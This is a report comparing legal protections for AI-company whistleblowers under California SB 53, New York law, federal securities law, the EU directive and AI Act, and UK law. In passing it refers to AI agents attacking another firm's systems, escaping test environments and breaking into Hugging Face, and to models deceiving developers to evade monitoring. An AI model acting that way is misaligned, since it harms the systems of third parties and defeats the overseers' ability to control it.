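OpenAI wants most safety concerns to go through ordinary discussion because resolving them requires a lot of context. In the example, a colleague might know that another team repeated the test under a different name, while an official in Sacramento would take weeks to find that out. The company can also withdraw a model within hours, and employees can raise the concern without disclosing secrets to outsiders. Someone who has just seen an agent attacking another firm's systems therefore has decisive reasons to tell the security team immediately.

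Some evidence suggests that internal reporting works. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. The reports may have let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

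AIWI recommends that employees with a high-stakes concern see an independent lawyer before they escalate it. A company's lawyers act for the company, so they have no duty to protect the reporter or to pass her report to the government. If she later sues, the company may claim its internal discussions of her report are confidential legal advice. A promise in a company policy usually doesn't override at-will employment, and some laws protect only people who have reported to the government. The Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection from retaliation doesn't cover people who report only to their employer.

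These positions conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who disagrees with a colleague about a safeguard should talk to the colleague. But when someone is accusing a senior person, or when a manager has already dismissed the concern, as in the example, taking a few days to find a lawyer rarely does much harm. The lawyer can advise the researcher on which documents she may keep, whether her report should mention SB 53, and whether she should also write to the attorney general. She can still report internally afterward.

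### Where "over 90%" comes from

The most striking argument for caution is AIWI's claim, credited to "Kohn et al.", that over 90% of retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Stephen Kohn is a whistleblower lawyer who leads the National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit that generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels. A month earlier, AIWI had stated that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally.

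The two figures cover different sets of cases, since one is for federal whistleblower laws in general and the other is only for the SEC. AIWI doesn't explain in either article which years the figures cover or how the cases were counted. Until somebody produces the underlying count, "over 90%" is best treated as a claim by an experienced advocate.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that 90% of internal reporters suffer retaliation, or that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because most people report internally first. If 90% of all reporters did so and both choices were equally risky, internal reporters would make up 90% of retaliation cases.

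The relative risk of retaliation for internal reporters depends heavily on how many reporters start inside. Among people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021, about 75% had first tried to resolve the matter internally. If that were true of all reporters, a 90% share of retaliation cases would make internal reporters three times as likely as others to end up in one, since (0.90 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.25) = 3. If 95% of reporters started inside, internal reporters would be about half as likely as others to end up in one. Award winners are an unusual group because their reports led to successful cases, so the 75% can't be assumed to hold for all reporters.

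Many people who first report a concern internally later report it to the government too, and the figure doesn't show which report the employer reacted to. It also leaves out employees who lost a promotion and never filed a case. None of the data is specific to AI companies.

A signed internal report may still carry more risk than a confidential tip to the SEC, because the tip may never reach the company and an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about. That risk is a reason to get advice and use an anonymous channel, but not to keep quiet inside the company.

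### A checklist for judging a channel

An employee, a board member or an outside evaluator can ask these questions about any developer's channel:

1. Can contractors, former staff and outside evaluators use it? They often see the same test results as employees.
2. Does it accept a danger that breaks no law and no company rule?
3. Does a safety report lead to an investigation with a written finding, or only to a check that the right people made the decision?
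4. Who investigates, and would that person look bad if the report were true?
5. Where does a report about the chief executive go? It should reach a board member who isn't an executive.
6. Which deadlines apply to safety reports in particular, and may the reporter go to the board herself if the company misses one or she disagrees with the outcome?
7. Who may learn her name without her consent, and has the company promised not to try to identify anonymous reporters?
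8. Could she enforce the promise of no retaliation in court? If the policy leaves this unclear, she should assume that she has only the protection the law gives her.
9. Does anyone check on safety reporters six months or a year later, when a poor performance review or a cancelled project might reveal retaliation that wasn't visible after 45 days?
10. Does the company publish how many reports it received, what it changed because of them and how many of the reporters still work there?
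11. Can a few engineers chosen at random explain how to use the channel without looking it up?

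## Which disclosures United States law protects

If a researcher's internal report leads to no action and she tells someone else, her legal protection from being fired depends on who she is, what she reports, whom she tells, and how good her reasons are for believing it. Failing to meet the requirements for any one of these is usually enough to lose the protection, even if the danger is real.

### Where no federal statute applies

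No federal law gives private-sector employees a general right to sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of statutes that each cover one industry or subject. These statutes protect railway workers who report breaches of federal rail safety law, and people who pack or transport food have similar protection, but AI workers have no such statute. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but Sayidali and colleagues note that it covers only government employees.

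If an OpenAI employee warns the Commerce Department that a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, and the company has broken no law by building it, no federal statute stops OpenAI from firing her. She would have to rely on state law. Where a state has no suitable statute, its courts may still let workers sue over a dismissal that violates a clearly established public policy. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that even lawyers will often struggle to predict whether a court would apply that rule in a given case.

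Five laws matter most to staff at AI companies:

| Law | Who is speaking | About what | To whom | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A breach of any statute, rule or regulation | Any government agency; a manager; a colleague who can investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause |
| SB 53 | "Covered employees" of frontier developers | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | The attorney general; a federal authority; a manager; another covered employee who can investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause |
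| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor; a public body, usually only after the employer has had a chance to act | Reasonable belief |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of publicly traded companies and some of their contractors | Certain kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency; Congress; a supervisor or internal investigator | Reasonable belief |
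| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | A breach of securities law | The SEC, and then others too, such as a manager | Reasonable belief |

Under each of these laws, an employee keeps her protection even if an investigation finds nothing wrong, as long as a reasonable person with her information could have believed what she reported.

### California's general law

Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, so the law their staff are most likely to need is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It protects employees whether or not reporting problems is part of their job (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024), which matters for safety staff because their job is mostly to find problems.

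The law also forbids an employer to punish an employee because it believes she "may disclose" a violation. Suppose a security team sees that an engineer has saved records of an illegal act and searched for an employment lawyer. If the company fires her because it expects her to go to a regulator, it breaks the law, even if she has told nobody. An employee who wins can receive a penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies, and the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

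According to the Institute for Law & AI, Section 1102.5 is narrower than New York's law because it doesn't cover contractors and protects only reports of legal violations. Someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law is therefore unprotected by it.

The section also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of "trade secret information". Almost any useful test record at an AI company contains something the company can call a trade secret, so a company that fired an employee for sending records to a regulator would probably rely on this exception. The federal immunity for confidential disclosures to officials would protect the employee from a trade secret lawsuit, but it would not give her back her job. She would be safer describing what happened in her own words and letting the agency ask the company for the records.

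### Whom SB 53 covers

California's legislature wrote SB 53 partly to protect people who report dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Its ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, including those whose revenue is too low for the law to require an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The ban protects the same people who can use that channel, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, these incidents include a theft of model weights that injures someone or damages property, a loss of control that injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The ban clearly covers someone who tests models for bioweapons knowledge and probably covers an engineer who guards the weights, but it does not cover recruiters or salespeople. It is less clear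 whether it covers a researcher who trains models and happens to notice one deceiving its monitors, because nobody made her responsible for detecting deception.

Since the law doesn't define "responsible", a company could dispute whether an employee is covered or write job descriptions narrowly. The notice requirement may help an employee who is unsure of her status. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying notices at work or by sending a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. If the company sent her the yearly notice, it will struggle to argue later that she wasn't covered.

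### What counts as catastrophic

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be foreseeable and "material". It must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

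This leaves out a lot of serious harm. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in a thousand separate conversations, killing one person each time, would not qualify, because no single incident would reach the threshold. The final law also doesn't cover a model that expertly helps terrorists use conventional explosives, an example the Institute for Law & AI gave when commenting on an earlier draft. The law excludes information people can easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share value.

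It is also unclear how likely a disaster has to be for the law to protect an employee who discloses the risk. Suppose an employee estimates a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the law gives a judge no way to decide whether a 1% chance is "material".

The incidents of summer 2026 show how hard this test could be to apply. Suppose an OpenAI employee had written to the attorney general in June that agents were escaping their test environment. Evading control is on the law's list, but the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later came nowhere near causing 50 deaths. The employee would have had to argue that something far worse could happen next. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether the law would protect someone who warned a government body about such a danger.

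Reporting a breach of SB 53's transparency rules is easier, because a covered employee doesn't have to show that anyone might die. The employee can report, for example, that a large developer skipped a test its own safety framework required or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Other employees can report such breaches too, because a breach of SB 53 violates state law and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation. This may well be SB 53's most useful contribution to whistleblowing.

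Like Anthropic's internal channel, this protection is limited by what the company has promised. Bullock and Arnold (2025) had warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees, but not for recruiters.

### Whom to tell, and what a court can do

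An employee can easily send a report under SB 53 to the wrong recipient. The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives reports of critical safety incidents, accepts them from the public, but it is not on the list of recipients to whom a covered employee may safely report a danger that breaks no law. A compliance officer who neither supervises the employee nor counts as a covered employee may also fall outside the list. If the employee also sends her report to the attorney general, whose whistleblower hotline she may use, the law clearly protects at least that disclosure.

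SB 53's employee provisions have no exception for trade secrets, so they are safer than section 1102.5 for someone who needs to show documents. But the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract, so staff on defence projects should get advice before relying on it.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and she has a lighter burden of proof than most dismissed workers. She can also ask the court to order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant the order, the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing.

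Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much money she could win. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and a proper deadline for suing, and predicts further litigation over remedies. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. Greenberg Traurig is probably right about compensation, because SB 53 preserves every other remedy in state law, and it would be odd to let someone sue over a dismissal and recover only her legal fees. Punitive damages are less certain. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million for other breaches do not apply to retaliation.

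It is hard to tell whether anyone used these protections in 2026. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general's yearly summaries of them don't begin until 2027. No retaliation lawsuit under the law appears to have become public by early December. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, but it isn't publicly known whether an employee's report contributed to the inquiry.

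### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

Early drafts of California's AI law would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final amendment limited the protection to employees. The article notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the change probably excluded many people.

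The legislature made the last changes within about a week. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, in the San Francisco Public Press, reports that a committee released a weaker version on August 29, 2025, and that the bill had dozens more additions and deletions by September 5. A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener told the newspaper on September 17 that he could not recall many of the details.

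Official documents explain the changes only in general terms. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Another analysis from the California Legislature describes a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener presumably wanted to avoid a second veto.

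That doesn't justify leaving out contractors, though it may explain why the legislature compromised. Protecting them would not have given anyone new access to secrets, because SB 53 protects only reports to the government or within the company. A contractor who tests a model for dangerous abilities sees the same results as an employee doing the same work, and the company can end her contract at least as easily as it can fire the employee.

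Some of the changes widened the law. The threshold fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the earlier draft that the Institute for Law & AI discussed to more than 50 in the final law. That draft also protected reports of false or misleading statements about how a company manages risk, while the final law protects reports of any breach of the transparency rules, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

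Critics also object that SB 53 relies too heavily on a small group of employees. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that the law leaves the "moral burden" of reporting to an ambiguously defined group, who may need free advice from charities and could lose their livelihoods. This is a fair criticism of SB 53 as a safety system, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the employee protections, since without the law these people would bear the same burden with less protection.

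### New York

New York has no special protection for AI workers, but its general law covers dangers from legal activity. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It sets no threshold of 50 possible victims. The law covers current and former employees in every kind of job, as well as self-employed contractors.

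This law generally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor, and to give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem, before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that a supervisor would conceal the evidence or already knows and won't act. There are also exceptions for danger to a child and for physical harm to the employee or someone else. Notifying the company first also gives a hostile manager time to prepare a reason to dismiss her. An employee who relies on an exception will want evidence that it applied.

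The law's remedies are clearer than SB 53's. An employee has two years after the retaliation to sue for her job back, lost pay, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. The law also treats a threat to report her to the immigration authorities as retaliation, which matters in an industry that employs many people on visas. But a court may order her to pay the employer's legal costs if it finds that her case had no basis in law or fact.

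New York briefly had an AI law with its own employee protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The original act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, removes those protections. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* also lists the absence of whistleblower protections as a difference from SB 53.

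The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will not itself protect anyone who reports a danger. Lawmakers dropped the section that would have done so, which is strange because California's law has a similar section and many of the other amendments copied that law. But section 740 still applies, so people who work in New York lose much less than Californians would if their legislature repealed SB 53's protections. An engineer in San Francisco generally can't rely on section 740, even if her company has an office in Manhattan.

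### When the danger is also a fraud on investors

Two federal laws, Sarbanes-Oxley, passed after the collapse of Enron, and Dodd-Frank, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, may protect an employee who reports an AI danger if the company lied to investors about safety. Neither law covers reports of danger alone. They would help an employee who believes her company claimed to have tested a model it never tested, provided that the claim misled investors.

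OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* describes the 2002 law, which protects employees who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator. The law covers publicly traded companies and subsidiaries whose results appear in their accounts. It therefore protects Google's staff but generally not staff at privately held developers, although it may cover contractors of listed companies. It would cover OpenAI if the company listed its shares. An employee dismissed for reporting can seek her job back and lost pay, but she has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

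The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and offers stronger remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee can go straight to federal court, normally has six years to file, and can recover twice her lost pay. If she earns $400,000 a year and wins after 18 months without work, she would recover $1.2 million before interest, compared with $600,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley. But she is protected only if she reports to the SEC before the company retaliates.

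In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation did not cover Paul Somers, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, a company that owns data centres, alleged that it fired him soon after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley.

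The justices explained that Dodd-Frank protects an employee who reports to both the SEC and her boss, even if the company punishes her for telling her boss. This gives her a strong reason to file with the SEC before she tells her boss, or on the same day. Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, notes that this could cost companies more, because regulators may learn of problems that companies could have resolved themselves. The US Chamber of Commerce had nevertheless supported Digital Realty because it feared a rise in expensive lawsuits.

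The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30% of the money it collects because of her report, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Awards have become less likely. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC paid only $60 million in awards in fiscal year 2025, a steep fall, and that under its current chairman it had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026. But a whistleblower's protection from dismissal does not depend on an award or on the SEC bringing a case.

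### Six disclosures

The results below assume a privately held frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, and an employee with good reasons for her belief. In the New York column, "after notice" means she must first give a supervisor a chance to act, unless one of the exceptions applies.

| Disclosure | Working in California | Working in New York |
|---|---|---|
| A safety engineer tells the state attorney general that a model could give expert help with a biological weapon. The company has broken no law. | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by section 740, after notice |
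| A recruiter tells the attorney general the same thing. | No statute protects her | Protected by section 740, after notice |
| A researcher tells her manager that a lawful launch would help people make conventional bombs. | No statute protects her | Protected by section 740 |
| The recruiter tells the attorney general that the company skipped a test its published safety framework requires. | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by section 740, after notice |
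| An accountant tells only her boss that the company lied to investors about a safety test. | Protected by section 1102.5, but not by Dodd-Frank | Protected by section 740, but not by Dodd-Frank |
| The safety engineer sends her warning about the biological weapon to an outside evaluator or a reporter. | No statute protects her | No statute protects her |

SB 53 is meant for people like the safety engineer in California. Her job is to assess the risks the law covers, which include biological weapons, and the law allows her to report to the attorney general. She still needs to explain how the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. A worry that the model is "too capable" would not be specific enough.

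The recruiter isn't covered, even if she saw the same test results in the same meeting, because assessing risk isn't her job. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect her either, because nobody has broken a law. If she were fired, she could argue in court that the firing violated public policy, but a judge might not agree. It would be safer for her to persuade a covered colleague to make the report, if she can.

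In California, SB 53 doesn't protect the researcher, even if she is a covered employee and reports to her own manager, because the dangers it covers don't include conventional bombs. The company may lawfully fire her for the report unless its policy against retaliation gives her an enforceable right or a court finds a breach of public policy. Many employees would assume that raising a concern with their own manager is always safe.

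The recruiter is in a much better position if she reports the skipped test. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so skipping the test violates state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation. Before reporting a danger, an employee should therefore check whether it also breaks one of the company's published commitments.

State law protects the accountant's report because lying to investors violates a statute and she told her boss, who has authority over her. But like Somers, she didn't tell the SEC, so she can't claim double her lost pay under Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her if the company were publicly listed.

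SB 53 does not protect the engineer's disclosure if she sends the same facts to a reporter or an outside evaluator. If she tells both the attorney general and a reporter, the law protects only her report to the attorney general. The company could say it fired her for talking to the reporter, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

### Should the law protect disclosures to private outsiders?

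After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that the law "probably shouldn't" protect them, Nolan reports. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers until more facts came out.

There are good reasons for his view. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and methods by hiring someone who had access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Government officials have legal duties to protect what they receive, whereas anyone can set up an organisation and call it a safety group. An employee who wants protection can already go to the attorney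 general, so it is reasonable to ask why she needs to tell someone else.

One reason is that the government may be unable to do much with her warning. Bullock and Arnold themselves told California's expert group that, without a dedicated process, officials might underuse or ignore whistleblowers' information. If the danger breaks no law, the attorney general may also have no power to stop it. An evaluator that has tested the company's models for months could judge the warning much sooner, and might persuade the company to run another test.

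Sayidali and colleagues point out that these outsiders already do a large share of serious safety testing, and that a company can cut off a tester who finds something inconvenient. They want the law to protect the testers. Transformer considers independent evaluators the best people to oversee models because they don't face an employee's conflicting incentives. But evaluators can only examine what they know about, and the employees who could tell them where to look risk being fired for doing so.

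A narrow rule could meet most of Bullock's concerns. It would protect an employee who discusses the subject of an evaluation with an evaluator the company has already hired or invited, as long as the evaluator must keep the information confidential. It would not cover model weights, unpublished training methods or details that would help an attacker. No rival could use it to obtain secrets, because the company chooses the evaluators. The rule might not have saved the three researchers' jobs, because some of the disputed information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites.

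The most serious objection to this rule is that companies might respond by inviting fewer evaluators. SB 53 would not stop them, because it requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessments but not to commission any. The rule would therefore work best alongside a duty to have models independently evaluated.

Bullock has a stronger argument about reporters, because a reporter has no duty to keep a company's secrets and nobody can take back a published mistake. But if the company and the government have both heard a warning and done nothing, a reporter may be the only person who can get them to act. The law could protect disclosures to the press in that situation without protecting employees who go to the press first.

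## How the European Union and the United Kingdom protect disclosures

The European Union and the United Kingdom protect some employees who go to the press after other routes have failed. The two differ in what an employee may report and whom she has to tell first.

### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health, personal data and network security. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating it. Staff may also report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely.

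The directive covers far more people than California's SB 53. It gives recruiters the same protection as safety engineers, and extends it to self-employed contractors, board members, trainees, former staff, and the employees of subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects job applicants who report something they learned while applying, and colleagues who help with a report. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it, so a reasonable mistake about the law doesn't remove the protection.

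Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and tell the person who made it within three months what they are doing about it. They must also keep that person's identity confidential. Unlike SB 53, the directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

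An employee can go straight to an outside authority without using that channel first, although member states must encourage her to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem and she sees no risk of retaliation. Companies also get some protection, because authorities may use trade secrets from a report only to follow it up, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

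The directive protects an employee who makes her information public, for example through a newspaper, if she meets any one of three conditions:

1. She reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit. Authorities have three months, or six in justified cases.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
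3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

If an employee meets a condition for protection and her employer then fires her, the court presumes that the disclosure was the reason, and the employer has to prove otherwise. No contract can take these rights away, so exit agreements like OpenAI's old ones could not lawfully have stopped a report that the directive covers. She is also not liable for revealing trade secrets if she reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach. A summary of a failed test would meet that standard much more easily than a whole folder of source code.

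The directive protects reports within the company, reports to authorities and disclosures to the public, but not private conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR. An employee could therefore have more protection for telling a newspaper than for telling METR, although METR would probably keep the details confidential. A company could close this gap by hiring an evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows. Talking to that evaluator would then count as an internal report.

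### How the AI Act comes under the directive

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Article 87*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. The provision took effect on August 2, 2026.

Developers' duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, had begun a year earlier. During that year, an employee who reported her company for breaking the new rules had no guaranteed protection. AIWI pointed out that she might already be protected if the same conduct broke another EU law that the directive covered, but she would have risked her job by relying on that argument. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, suggested product safety rules as one possibility, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

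The EU did not postpone the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. In late 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, confirms that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. If the EU delays a rule, staff have no breach of it to report until it applies.

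Article 87 covers only infringements, not lawful dangers, but the AI Act makes many dangers unlawful. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. A company would probably also be in breach if it knew its model helped people make biological weapons and did nothing.

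However, the limits of these duties are unclear. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but may not cover future incidents. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that a danger in an unreleased model breaks no rule. An employee could answer that she was reporting a breach that was very likely to occur once the model was released.

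### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can use it, anonymously and in any EU language. A secure inbox lets officials ask questions without learning who the person is.

The AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a disclosure within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it aims to tell the whistleblower what it has done.

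The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the tool's use, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has received. It may also have too few staff to act on them. Days before the new powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people.

An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but the directive protects only people whose working relationship comes under EU law. California's section 1102.5 protects reports that someone broke American law, so it probably wouldn't help her either, and her main protection would be anonymity.

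### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The directive does not apply in Britain, where most of Google DeepMind's London staff would rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. Irwin Mitchell's *How effective is the law at protecting whistleblowers?* (2025) explains that the act protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage or the deliberate concealment of any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment to this list in April 2026. The protection applies from a worker's first day, according to CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff.

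The British act's health and safety category covers dangers that break no law and has no threshold of 50 victims, which makes the act broader than SB 53 in this respect. But if the danger hasn't happened yet, it must be "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* an appeal tribunal held that this means more probable than not. A company could use that ruling against an employee who thinks its model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. She could reply that exposing people to such a risk already endangers them, but a tribunal might disagree.

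A breach of foreign law also counts as wrongdoing, so a London researcher can report that her company has broken the EU's AI Act. What else she has to show depends on whom she tells:

| Recipient | What the worker needs besides the basic test |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or a lawyer advising her | Nothing |
| A "prescribed person", usually a regulator | A reasonable belief that the matter is within its remit and that the information is substantially true |
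| Anyone else, including a newspaper or an outside evaluator | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true; no motive of personal gain; a disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances. She must also have told her employer or a prescribed person already, or expect punishment for doing so, or, if no prescribed person covers the matter, expect the employer to hide or destroy evidence |
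| Anyone else, about an exceptionally serious failure | The same belief in its truth, no personal gain and a reasonable disclosure, but no need to have told anyone first |

Unlike the directive, the act could therefore protect a private warning to METR. In judging whether a disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received it, how serious the problem was, whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality to others, and how the employer responded to any earlier report. A disclosure to an evaluator that keeps information confidential should meet this test more easily than one to a newspaper.

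UK whistleblowing law protects fewer people than EU law does. The whistleblowing charity Protect reports that the Court of Appeal refused to extend protection to job applicants outside the National Health Service, and people who are truly self-employed usually aren't protected either.

### Who receives AI safety reports in Britain

The UK government keeps a list of prescribed persons and the subjects on which each may receive disclosures. No entry covers AI safety as such, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not appear to be on the list. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates their work.

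A researcher may still find a regulator whose remit overlaps with her concern. The Information Commissioner's Office covers misuse of personal data and received 252 whistleblowing disclosures in the year to March 2024, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The Health and Safety Executive can receive reports of work that puts the public at risk, which arguably includes training a dangerous model, but its inspectors know much more about factories than about language models. Members of Parliament are also on the list of prescribed persons, but only for subjects that another entry covers.

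If a UK employee reports to a body that isn't on the official list for her subject, she has to meet the same test as if she had told a newspaper. This applies to reports to the EU's AI Office, even about a breach of the AI Act. Adding the AI Security Institute to the list would be an easy improvement. Its staff could understand a report about a model's abilities, and employees would no longer have to guess which regulator to tell. However, the institute can't order a company to fix anything, so it would need to pass some reports to a body that can.

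### Reform in 2026

In October 2026 the British government opened a consultation by publishing the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). The consultation runs until January 8, 2027. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government is asking whether the existing categories of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks and whether to protect more groups of people. It may also drop the requirement that a worker who discloses information to a regulator must believe it is substantially true. That would help a worker who has seen one alarming test result but not the full record.

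UK employers with 50 or more staff might have to maintain a whistleblowing procedure and follow up disclosures, much as employers in the EU do. This is not yet law, and the government has set no date for it. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed whistleblower protection among ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI.

One change already in effect generally gives workers six months instead of three to bring a claim over an employer's act on or after October 1. A dismissed whistleblower who wants a tribunal to keep her pay going until the hearing has to apply within seven days, a limit the government may extend to 14.

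Ireland is also reviewing its law. *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views* (Loughlin, 2026) reported in November that the government would consult the public on how the system works in practice.

### The same warning in Dublin, London and San Francisco

Suppose a researcher finds that a model her company has released gives expert help with a biological weapon. She reports it internally, and after four months the company has done nothing. She describes the danger to a newspaper without revealing the dangerous answers or any trade secrets, and the company fires her.

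In Dublin, she has to show that she was entitled to go public. The four months of silence don't satisfy the directive's first condition, because she never told an authority. Member states may protect more disclosures than the directive requires, so she should ask an Irish lawyer whether the ignored internal report is enough there. Otherwise she can argue, and would probably win, that a released model that helps people make biological weapons is a manifest danger with a risk of irreversible damage. Irish law also covers dangers to health or safety even when no law is broken, so she doesn't depend entirely on the AI Act.

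She would have been safer reporting to the AI Office first and waiting for an answer, but this could have taken three to six months, during which anyone could have used the model.

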